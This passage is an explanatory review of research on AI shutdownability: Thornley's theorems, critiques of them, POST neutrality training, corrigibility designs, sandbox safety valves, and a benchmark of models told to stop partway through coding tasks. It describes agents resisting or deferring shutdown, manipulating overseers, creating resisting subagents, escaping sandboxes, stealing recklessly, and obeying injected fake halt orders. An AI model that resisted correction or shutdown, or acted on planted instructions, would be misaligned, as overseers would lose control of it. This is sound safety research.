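So *f* < *g* < *h*. Next, either somebody presses the button and the agent shuts down at once, or nobody does and it carries on. The three options change only the chances of these two outcomes.

According to the First Theorem, an agent that meets six conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers the future in which the button stays unpressed, and Cause if it prefers the future in which somebody presses the button. Thornley also considers, for each condition, whether an agent could violate it and still be useful.

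| Condition | What it requires | Could a useful agent break it and stay shutdownable? |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available | Utility indifference breaks it, but has the failures described above |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it will do at the next step and judges its present options accordingly | An agent that cannot think one step ahead is hard to use |
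| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent does not mind whether it tried to interfere, only what came of it | The most natural candidate, but hard to train reliably |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two equally good prospects makes no difference | Perhaps, but it is hard to see how this would help |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Perhaps, but it is hard to see how this would help |
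| Better Chances | The agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A, with B otherwise | Sensible action under uncertainty seems to need it |

The proof starts with Backward Induction, which implies that the agent treats each option as a gamble between being shut down and carrying on. Given the two indifference conditions, Transitivity and Option Set Independence, carrying on is equally good for the agent whichever option led to it, and so is being shut down. The options therefore differ only in their odds. If the chances of shutdown *f*, *g* and *h* are 10, 30 and 90 per cent, the options offer a 90, 70 and 10 per cent chance of carrying on. By Better Chances, an agent that prefers carrying on chooses the option with a 90 per cent chance of it, and one that prefers shutdown chooses the option with a 10 per cent chance.

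Interfering carries no penalty in this setting, so an agent that only slightly prefers to stay on chooses Prevent just as reliably as one that cares about nothing else.

### What a request to stop changes

Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem describes only an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog that picks up something foul on a walk would rather eat it, but prefers to drop it once told to. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a human may ask the agent to shut down, and argues that the request changes two things.

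One factor is what the agent believes. Suppose it expects a plan to gain 100, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster that scores −10,000. Carrying on is worth 89.9 to it and shutting down is worth 0. An urgent request might raise its estimate of the chance of disaster to 2 per cent. Carrying on is then worth −102, so the agent prefers to be off. The First Theorem still applies, but the prediction changes from Prevent to Cause.

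In the off-switch game, the agent accepts shutdown because it treats the human's request as evidence that it would otherwise cause harm. This depends on the agent trusting the human's judgement. An agent that doesn't care about the harm learns only that somebody is about to press the button. An agent that looks ahead may also disable the button before anyone has spoken, when it has no request to learn from. An agent that values what people tell it would have a reason not to do that, but then it stays shutdownable because it respects people.

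A request also involves respect for people. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about human preferences will not be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it, even if the results are otherwise the same. Such an agent violates the condition called Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Thornley considered training agents to dislike interfering with the button, but worried that the dislike might be too narrow or too weak. An agent punished for blocking access to the button may learn to avoid only that, and still use misleading arguments, set up a decoy button or get another agent to block access. A weak dislike might last throughout training but give way when the agent meets an unusually good opportunity to interfere. Thornley thinks nobody can yet rule out either problem. Soares and colleagues similarly thought that penalizing deception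 would lead the agent to search for methods that the penalty's wording did not cover.

Thorstad replies that designers need to train this dislike only if the agent would otherwise ignore an emphatic warning and cause a catastrophe. That assumption is much stronger than Thornley's premise that AI agents will not always do what people want, because an agent can disobey without causing a catastrophe, as dogs sometimes do.

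The reply is fair about existential catastrophe, where Thornley's theorem does not show that an agent would resist shutdown. But Thornley's problem also covers ordinary shutdowns, such as when people want to save money or replace the agent with a newer model. A modest respect for people might keep an agent from ending the world but not from finishing its task before it shuts down. Thornley also asks for assurance, and the hope that an agent has learned enough respect for people in training does not provide it.

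### An agent that tells outcomes apart is seldom indifferent

The First Theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button. The Second Theorem shows that an agent meeting its conditions can rarely lack such a preference. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which requires the agent either to prefer one of any two prospects or to be exactly indifferent between them. If such an agent is indifferent between X and Y and prefers Z to X, it must also prefer Z to Y.

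Thornley illustrates this with an agent whose job is to discover facts. It shuts down after either a short run or a long run, and can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2. Since it prefers a long run with 3 facts to a long run with 2, it must also prefer the long run with 3 to the short run with 3. By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent between any given short run and at most one long run.

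A short run can be paired with a long one in 36 ways, and the agent can be indifferent between the two runs in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the short run or the long one, so by the First Theorem it will interfere with the button whenever the button decides between them.

Thornley admits that the example is "unduly precise", since a useful agent need only prefer more facts by and large. The 30 pairs are also only possible comparisons, and their number doesn't show how often an agent will face them. Even so, the more finely an agent distinguishes good results from bad ones, the fewer cases remain in which it doesn't care whether somebody presses the button. The theorem would not apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences, an idea Thornley has since pursued.

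### Patience raises the price an agent will pay

The First Theorem also assumes that interfering uses no resources. In practice it takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have used for its task, so a slight preference might not be worth acting on. The Third Theorem concerns how much the agent would give up to interfere.

Suppose the fact-discovering agent is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 facts at the first. Thornley reasons as follows:

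1. The agent prefers "0 facts, then 101, then shutdown" to "50 facts, then 0, then shutdown".
2. A step in which it discovers nothing is worth nothing to it, so it is indifferent between "50 facts, then 0, then shutdown" and "50 facts, then shutdown".
3. It therefore prefers "0 facts, then 101, then shutdown" to "50 facts, then shutdown".

The agent would therefore give up 50 facts now to avoid being shut down at the next step, and it could devote all the resources it would have used to find them to keeping the button from being pressed. An agent that valued later facts as much as earlier ones would give up as many as 100.

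The general theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and that the agent cares only about when it is shut down and how well it does at each step. An agent that prefers an ordinary future to having it cut short will make a sacrifice for a better future that avoids shutdown. One that prefers having it cut short will make a sacrifice to be shut down before a worse future arrives. An agent indifferent between the two will make both kinds of sacrifice. More patient agents will make larger sacrifices.

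Designers could make agents impatient by giving less reward for later results. But each action counts as a step, so an agent with no patience at all would look no further than its next action and would be nearly useless. Any patience designers add to make the agent useful also increases how much it will give up to control its button. Thornley thinks the approach is promising if people can ensure that tampering requires a bigger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make. The theorem covers only how much the agent is willing to give up. An agent willing to give up 50 facts may still be unable to reach the button, however hard it tries.

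### Which goals training leaves open

Thornley's theorems show that agents act on their preferences about shutdown, but not whether those preferences will favour staying on or being shut down. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses that question for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions.

Training covers only some situations, and many goals would lead to the same ideal behaviour in all of them. Krakovna and Kramar call these goals the training-compatible set. Their example is an agent that learned to play the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin always lay at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" were both compatible goals. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

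Now suppose the agent reaches a situation it never met in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to further unfamiliar states, including nine that it can reach and then stay in. A goal in the training-compatible set can give these states any values. One such goal gives 5 points, once, for being shut down and 0.2 points for each step spent in any of the nine. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10 per cent, staying in one of the nine forever is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, which is less than 5, so the agent shuts down.

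Swapping two of the values creates a new goal in which shutting down scores 0.2 and one of the nine states scores 5. Staying in that state is worth 50, so the agent avoids shutdown. The new goal fits the training exactly as well as the old one, because the two differ only in situations that training never reached. There are nine such swaps, so for every compatible goal that favours shutdown there are at least nine that don't.

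In general, if the agent can keep returning to *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that if training picks one of the compatible goals at random, the trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

Thorstad finds that last assumption implausible. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake will almost certainly walk away, even if they have never seen one before. If they chose at random, the chance of walking away would be at most one half, and would fall with each additional option. People walk away because they apply what they have already learned about theft and snakes. Current AI models also learn general features of situations, so one that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour requests to stop may honour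 them in new situations.

The objection does not refute the counting argument. Most goals compatible with good behaviour in training still favour avoiding shutdown, but it does not follow that training will probably produce one of them. A defender could reply that the choice of goal need not be strictly random. With nine swaps, avoiding shutdown remains the likelier result unless training makes each shutdown-favouring goal at least nine times as likely as each of its nine swapped versions. But training that teaches general concepts could easily favour one goal over another by much more than that, so the defender needs evidence about which goals real training favours.

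CoinRun is some evidence that general lessons can be the wrong ones, since "run to the end" is also a general lesson. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, answers that many such examples come from very simple systems. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake, but any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake. However, a model that can explain a mistake may still make it, and an agent trained mostly to finish its tasks has had plenty of practice at continuing.

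Krakovna and Kramar list other simplifying assumptions they would like to see relaxed. One is that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any it knows from training, which would seldom be true of an agent interrupted during ordinary work. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) aims for a sounder argument by dropping the assumption that agents maximise a sum of rewards over time. It argues in general decision-theoretic terms that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but does not try to show that this makes advanced AI catastrophically dangerous.

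Thorstad does accept one concern close to Krakovna and Kramár's result, that current training may give agents too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks. Including more of both in training would probably make agents safer.

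## Designs meant to make agents accept shutdown

Thornley's theorems apply only to agents that meet their conditions, so a designer can try to build an agent that violates one of those conditions, as utility indifference does. One newer design drops the Completeness condition, so that the agent has no preference about when it stops. Another makes the agent care about the switch itself, which violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. A third approach accepts the theorems but drops the ban on causing shutdown, so designers can build an agent that wants to be off.

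### No preference about how long to run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a full run up to shutdown, and its length is the number of steps it lasts. A POST agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes picks X and sometimes picks Y.

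Under POST, the fact-discovering agent still prefers 3 facts to 2 in runs of the same length. But it has no preference between any short run and any long one, even if the short run yields no facts and the long run yields 5. An agent with complete preferences would have to be exactly indifferent between all these runs, which is impossible if it prefers more facts in runs of the same length. Thornley calls the POST agent's lack of preference a preferential gap, meaning that it survives a small improvement to one side. Similarly, someone torn between teaching and law may stay torn after the law firm adds £500 to its offer. Because the agent has gaps in all 36 pairs of short and long runs, the Second Theorem doesn't apply to it.

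Thornley argues that an agent that picks run lengths at random need not resist shutdown at random too. He says a competent agent outside training never chooses between guaranteed run lengths, because there is some chance of shutdown at each step whatever it does. Its options are therefore lotteries over the same set of lengths, and it can have firm preferences between those lotteries.

Thornley illustrates these preferences with an ice-cream shop where a spinning wheel picks your flavour. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, a POST agent won't give anything up to shift probability from one run length to another, a property Thornley calls Neutrality. The proof requires that the agent lack preferences between lotteries over different lengths as well as between trajectories of different lengths, and that it refuse to give anything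 up to shift probability between options it has no preference between.

Take an agent that cares only about paperclips and can resist shutdown at a cost of one paperclip:

| | Chance of a one-step run | Paperclips in that run | Chance of a two-step run | Paperclips in that run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

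An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent compares its options separately for each length of time it might run. It finds that resisting yields one fewer paperclip in every case, so it allows the shutdown. The design is attractive because it works even though the agent's goal is a bad one. Thornley argues that resisting nearly always means giving something up, so neutral agents will nearly always allow shutdown.

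Thornley discusses several exceptions. A paperclip agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient. Several independent off-switches would prevent this. An agent might also take having resisted and still running as evidence of its own power, and so expect 10 paperclips from the second step. Resisting then looks better for two-step runs and worse for one-step runs, so Neutrality no longer determines which option it chooses. Thornley expects such an agent to put as little as possible into resisting, so its resistance would fail.

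A neutral agent can also manage the news, like the utility-indifferent agent that builds an arm to press its button. Suppose an agent is certain to get $2, and a coin toss decides whether a third step would bring $3 more or nothing. If the toss goes well, people will probably shut the agent down before the third step. If the agent builds a robot to block that shutdown, more of the three-step runs will be lucky ones, and their average payoff will rise from $2.50 to $3.33. Thornley answers that the robot would use resources and that the agent would build it in the cheapest way, probably in plain view. If the robot costs $1, it isn't worth building. But by the same arithmetic, it is worth building if it costs less than about 42 cents, so Thornley's answer depends on people keeping such schemes expensive.

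POST does not forbid an agent from creating subagents that resist shutdown. Thornley notes that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that the agent would probably have to run its own training process to make a capable agent that isn't neutral, which people could watch for. This is less reassuring when an agent can download someone else's open-weight model and run it without any training.

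### Training and testing for neutrality

The training method is a reward called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent moves around a gridworld, a small maze of squares, collecting coins. Its run ends after a fixed number of steps unless it steps on a square that delays shutdown. It plays the same maze many times in a row without being able to tell the runs apart, and for a coin of value *c* it receives

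λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here *i* is the number of the current run, *n* is how many earlier runs had the length the agent has now chosen, *k* is how many lengths are available, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. The fraction c/m rewards the agent for doing well given the length, while the power of λ cuts the reward for lengths it has chosen too often. If λ is 0.9, *k* is 2, and the first four runs were all long, an agent that collects all it can in the fifth run earns 0.81 if that run is long and 1.23 if it is short. The agent does best by mixing the lengths evenly and collecting all it can in each.

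Researchers score the result in two ways:

Neutrality score = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

Usefulness score = Σ P(l) × (expected coins in runs of length l) / (most coins possible in runs of length l)

P(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length *l*. With two lengths, the Neutrality score runs from 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length to 1 for an agent that chooses each length half the time. The score measures how evenly the agent mixes lengths, whereas Neutrality in Thornley's proof means that the agent would not give anything up to influence shutdown.

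Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents with DReST, and the agents learned to be useful and neutral in this sense. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks and tested them in mazes they had not seen in training. Agents trained with two standard learning algorithms scored about 0.75 on Neutrality and 0.74 on Usefulness. For the two algorithms, the Usefulness scores were 11 and 18 per cent higher than those of agents trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that random choice keeps the agents from fitting the training mazes too closely.

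They also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written prompts. Each prompt offered two short runs and two long runs, with one good and one bad option at each length. A separate test, unlike anything in the training, let the models delay shutdown. As in the paperclip example, doing so raised the expected score but lowered the score for every run length.

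| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The bottom two rows matter most, because the models had not been trained on such choices and the theory predicted the direction of the change. But the theory also predicts that a neutral agent never accepts a lower score to delay shutdown, and these models still gave that choice a probability of 0.23 to 0.30. Llama also overgeneralised from its training. It became less likely to delay shutdown even when the delay left its score unchanged or improved it for every run length. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer,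 and training reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 per cent.

All these models chose from labelled options with the scores written out, which is very different from working as an agent on a computer. Cullen and colleagues plan to test more complex agents. They have not yet tested whether POST is easier to instil than good values, and the case for using it as a failsafe depends on that.

### What neutrality costs

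Thorstad objects that the Usefulness score hides a loss of performance. In the example, a run lasts two steps, and the agent can add three more by pressing a delay button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins in the maze. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, yet both agents get the maximum Usefulness score because each collects as much as it can in the time it has. If the short run yields 2 and the long run 6, the ordinary agent averages 6 and the neutral one 4. Thorstad adds that the loss grows without limit as the long run's yield rises, though with only two possible run lengths the neutral agent always collects, on average, at least half of what was available.

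Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not having paid their taxes. This ignores how paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had discussed a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. You should pay because you prefer paying and keeping your windscreen to not paying and losing it. A POST agent has no such preference for running longer, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This defends the agent's consistency, but Thorstad objects that its users lose out.

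Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would be closer to the usual meaning of usefulness. They avoid that measure because an agent that did well on it would prefer longer runs and so might resist shutdown. For usefulness in the usual sense, they rely on Thornley, who argues that a neutral agent outside training will not choose at random. Thornley proves that, under a few more conditions, the agent adds up its expected score for each run length and ignores how likely each length is. It therefore behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect its chances of shutdown. Such an agent still invests, giving up $1 for its user now to get $3 at the next step.

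In Thorstad's maze, however, this reply makes the loss bigger. If pressing the delay button takes a step that the agent could have used to get a coin, an agent that thinks its chances of shutdown are fixed won't press it. In practice, people can limit the loss by extending the run themselves. A neutral agent keeps working for as long as they leave it on, and it falls short only where they would have wanted it to arrange more time itself.

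Thornley describes a more worrying problem, recklessness. An agent that makes money for its user can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn a further $100 if it is still running at the next step. Honest work carries a 1 per cent chance of early shutdown and theft a 99 per cent chance. Honest work therefore brings in $100 on average and theft about $3. The neutral agent still steals, because theft brings in more if it is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) and more if it is not ($102 rather than $101). Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, and that only POST has to be right the first time because everything else can be corrected later. This is a good reply where people notice the harm and can undo it, but the threat of shutdown does not deter this agent as it might an ordinary one.

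A neutral agent can still protect itself from some things that would stop it. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so being wrecked by a car does not count as shutdown, and a rubbish-collecting robot will wait for a gap in the traffic. A power cut without the signal also counts as damage, and the agent may use resources to prevent it.

### Ranking the switch above the task

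The computer scientist Aran Nayebi starts *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* with an impossibility result. It covers agents that maximise a single stream of reward and can tamper with that reward, in worlds where some catastrophes earn slightly more than nothing. No single reward function makes such an agent meet all five of the conditions that Soares and colleagues set for the button model in every world of this kind. Nayebi's alternative scores five things separately:

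1. **Deference.** The agent gets +1 for waiting for a human's approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access.** It loses points for changing the chance that the off-switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It gets +1 if everything it tells people is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution.** It loses points for side effects that change how well other goals could be achieved.
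5. **The task.** It gets between −B and B for its ordinary work.

The agent adds up the five scores using weights α₁ to α₅, set so far apart that gains lower down the list can't make up for a loss near the top. One condition is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

Acting without approval moves the deference score from +1 to −1, which loses the agent 2α₁. The most it could gain on truthfulness, caution and the task is 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅. The agent therefore waits for approval when α₁ is greater than α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅.

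Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game the agent's best policy is always to wait, leave the switch as it was, tell the truth and avoid side effects, and to do the task well only as far as these allow. The result holds whatever each side knows and however often the human errs, so it covers the cases in which Garber and colleagues found that an AI would bypass a rational person. However, the agent also defers to people it would do better to overrule. For example, it would defer to a toddler riding in a self-driving car and ask before picking up each mug.

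The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the switch. In the version with many rounds, choosing "off" always leads to a state that the agent never leaves. The model therefore does not cover a switch that fails when somebody uses it, or an operator who later restarts the agent from its stored weights. The switch-access score penalises any change, for better or worse, from what would have happened had the agent done nothing, so an agent that finds a broken off-switch loses points by repairing it. It gains none by reporting the fault, since its truthfulness score is just as high if it keeps quiet. Soares and colleagues had asked for an agent that would either repair such a switch or report the fault.

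Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, to scores that the agent has learned imperfectly, and to agents that create subagents. The subagents are safe by construction because each inherits the same five scores. For many rounds and imperfectly learned scores, Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability of failure. This limit rises with the errors in learning and planning.

As it stands, the many-round theorem gives little assurance about an agent on a long task, because its conditions are much stricter than they look. Let γ be the value the agent places on a reward one step later, relative to the same reward now. The safety margin for caution, which is at most α₄, has to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by B. The other conditions make that sum more than 4.5 times α₄, so γ has to be below 0.1. An agent that values the next step's reward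 at less than a tenth of this step's has almost none of the patience that useful work requires. With γ that low, the upper bound on the probability of failure also grows more than tenfold with each extra round, and it soon passes 100 per cent unless the errors are minute.

Obedience does not ensure good results either. Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can do net harm. The proof that the agent in this framework does not do net harm assumes that a human switches it off whenever she should. Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that somebody might have tampered with, whether it will ever break the rules, though checking a fixed number of steps is feasible. The framework is not ready to use on today's language models, because researchers still have to work out how to train a model to have the five scores.

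### An agent whose main goal is to be off

By the First Theorem, an agent that prefers shutdown will reliably try to cause it. Martin, Everitt and Hutter in 2016, and later Goldstein and Robinson, suggested using this by giving an agent the goal of shutting down and making useful work the means to it. The goal alone does not ensure that the agent does this work. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent from the 2016 work that receives zero reward when it is off and negative reward otherwise. It shuts itself down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

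In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being off, but making shutdown so hard to achieve that only a worryingly capable AI could manage it. Such an AI would turn itself off. A weaker one would do useful work instead, either because being helpful is its secondary goal or because people have promised to shut it down in return for good work.

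One design uses two sandboxes (closed computing environments), one inside the other. The AI works in the inner sandbox and communicates with people through a restricted channel such as text messages. A simple, fast and reliable off-button sits between the inner and outer walls. Designers make the outer wall as strong as they can but deliberately keep the inner wall weak, so that an AI with any capability that would worry them can quickly get through it. If they fear that the AI might gain free access to the internet, they can set up a public web page and shut the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. If they fear that it might understand people well enough to manipulate them, they can set puzzles about what people are thinking and open the inner wall if the AI solves them.

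Conitzer offers an informal theorem that nobody will ever create a dangerous AI this way. It assumes that for every dangerous set of capabilities there is a lower set such that:

1. the lower set is enough to break out of the inner sandbox;
2. people will try an AI somewhere between the two levels, and finish evaluating it before they try a stronger one;
3. that AI will immediately break out and press the button;
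4. people will then stop creating stronger AIs.

The two-line proof is that anyone building a dangerous AI would first have tested an intermediate one, which would have switched itself off, and they would have stopped there. Conitzer says the assumptions are strong and is more interested in what they reveal. The proof assumes that designers think of every dangerous capability in advance, that progress comes without sudden jumps, that the AI pursues the goal it was given, and that people heed the warning. A company might instead strengthen the inner wall each time its AI got out, until the AI was dangerous and could no longer reach the button.

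An AI stuck in the inner sandbox still wants to be off and can still talk to people, so it has a motive to manipulate them into pressing the button or helping it escape. Conitzer answers that if it can do this, the inner wall was too strong. An AI able to manipulate people could surely get one of them to visit the web page, and the puzzles should be easier to solve than a person is to manipulate. Conitzer concedes that designers may misjudge this. Not every attempt at manipulation would need much skill, since the AI could behave badly until somebody switched it off, as Soares and colleagues feared. The promise of shutdown in return for good work helps if the AI believes it and finds good work the quicker route to shutdown.

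Other problems arise after the AI escapes. It might start other AIs to make sure it stays off, or delay shutting down to finish its secondary task first. Conitzer proposes telling it to shut down quickly and gracefully, but admits that these instructions are hard to specify.

The AI may also waste time on escape attempts. Conitzer thinks designers can ensure that an AI soon does better by giving up and getting on with its work, though even a little wasted time might deter companies. A less obvious problem is that people might come to rely on an AI for years before it found the way out, so Conitzer recommends puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves.

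### Learning under interruption

Safe interruptibility, which Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2016, deals with the narrower problem that frequent interruptions during learning can distort what an agent learns. Suppose a robot can take a route worth 10, on which people stop it half the time, or a route worth 6, on which they never do. The SARSA algorithm scores each action by what the robot actually did next, interruptions included. It rates the first route at about 5, so the robot learns to avoid the place where people stop it. Q-learning scores each action by the best thing the robot could have done next, so it still rates the first route at 10 and the robot keeps taking it.

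As Cullen and colleagues note, Orseau and Armstrong suggest training agents with an algorithm of this kind, such as Q-learning or a modified SARSA, and the proposal is one of the few with experimental support. It leaves all of Thornley's conditions in place, because it concerns how an agent learns, not what it wants. A robot that has learned without distortion may still work out that being switched off would keep it from getting the 10 points.

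## What current models do when told to stop

Current AI agents work through long tasks that someone may want to interrupt, so researchers can observe how they respond to an order to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off a recording of an agent's work partway through, insert an order to shut down and ask a model to continue. The team, which includes Thornley, ran 63,000 of these tests.

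### A stop order partway through a job

They tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three sets of software tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix bugs reported in real software projects. In Terminal-Bench 2, they do jobs by typing commands into a computer. SWE-chat consists of real developers' sessions with coding agents. Every model received six different orders, each at ten points in every recording:

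- a plain request to stop now;
- an emergency halt from a human overseer;
- a notice that a production system was down and needed the agent's resources;
- a shutdown signal from a scheduler;
- a notice that the requesting team had cancelled the task;
- a warning that the agent had used 95 per cent of its budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

A model could stop, defer, reject the order or ask for proof of who sent it. Biyani and colleagues counted deferring, rejecting and carrying on with the task as non-compliance. The test software blocked any further task commands, so the results show what the models chose to do, not whether a running agent shut down.

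### Proof of who sent the order

An agent has good reason to doubt an unexpected order. It reads files that strangers may have written, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. Biyani and colleagues gave the models a way to settle the question with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It works as follows:

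1. For each order, a controller program outside the agent's reach creates a new pair of keys.
2. The controller signs the full text of the order together with the task's identifier and the time of issue, then discards the private key.
3. The model's instructions, which it has before the interruption, identify the trusted operator by a fingerprint, a short code computed from the public key.
4. The order arrives with a reminder that the model can verify it.
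5. If the model asks for a check, the controller tests the signature and reports that it is valid and matches the fingerprint. The model then decides whether to stop.

The check was optional. GPT-5.6-Sol used it in only 7 to 23 per cent of cases, depending on the task set, but still stopped at least 98 per cent of the time. A model can also verify an order to stop and then keep working. A chip that needs a signed operating licence is designed to prevent this.

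### How often the models carried on

Most models nearly always complied:

| Non-compliance (%) | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | under 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

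These rates leave out replies that neither stopped nor attempted any work, such as empty or badly formatted ones, which would also matter to an operator who needs an agent to stop. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen gave a valid stop command only 74 per cent of the time and DeepSeek 72 per cent.

Compliance depended on the wording and timing of the order. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27 per cent of the notices about a production outage but only 2 per cent of the notices that the task was cancelled. DeepSeek's non-compliance on SWE-bench rose from 1.6 per cent for orders in the first tenth of the recording to 6.1 per cent for those in the last. Over the same span, Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, largely because it judged late orders suspicious less often.

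Some models carried on after the controller had confirmed the signature. This happened after about 0.3 per cent of successful checks on SWE-bench, 0.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.1 per cent on SWE-chat. On SWE-chat, these cases made up 61 per cent of all non-compliance, and in most of them the model deferred the shutdown. In one test, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then deferred it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

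Models that checked the signature complied more often. Qwen's non-compliance rate on Terminal-Bench was 1.8 per cent after a successful check and 28.7 per cent otherwise. This gap doesn't show that checking made the models comply, because checking was optional and a model that has already classified an order as fake may skip the check.

A separate AI model sorted the non-compliant replies by the reason they gave:

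| Stated reason (% of non-compliant replies) | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| The order looks suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Agrees to stop, but defers | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Treats the order as a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Other | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

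Some of these replies look like misunderstandings. After one token-budget warning, Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18 per cent of the plain requests to stop, the highest rate for any order there. But in nearly half of all non-compliant replies to that request, the model agreed to stop and then used the wrong command.

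### Ignoring real orders and obeying fake ones

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check, sending each order once per task. Non-compliance mostly rose. On Terminal-Bench it went from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen, from 3.9 to 29.1 per cent for Kimi and from 0 to 23 per cent for Fable 5. These comparisons exaggerate the change, because replies in which the model neither stopped nor did any work counted as non-compliance only in the runs without the check.

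Counting every reply without a valid stop command makes the two sets of runs comparable. The last column of the table below covers the opposite error, stopping when the agent should have kept working. For that test, the researchers planted the emergency-halt order in data the agent read during Terminal-Bench tasks, such as code files and spreadsheets. The order was fake, so the right response was to ignore it and continue the task.

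| Terminal-Bench 2 | Did not stop for a real order, check available | Did not stop for a real order, no check | Stopped for a fake order, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
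| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

DeepSeek is the exception to the rise. It stopped far more reliably without the check, perhaps because the extra instructions led it to format its replies wrongly.

Without the check, models that obey real orders tend to obey fake ones too. Gemini stopped for 96 per cent of the real orders and 81 per cent of the fakes, while Qwen ignored every fake and almost half the real orders. DeepSeek did fairly well at both obeying real orders and ignoring fakes, so the trade-off is not strict. The figures for fakes may be somewhat high, because models obeyed real orders most readily when they used the emergency-halt wording.

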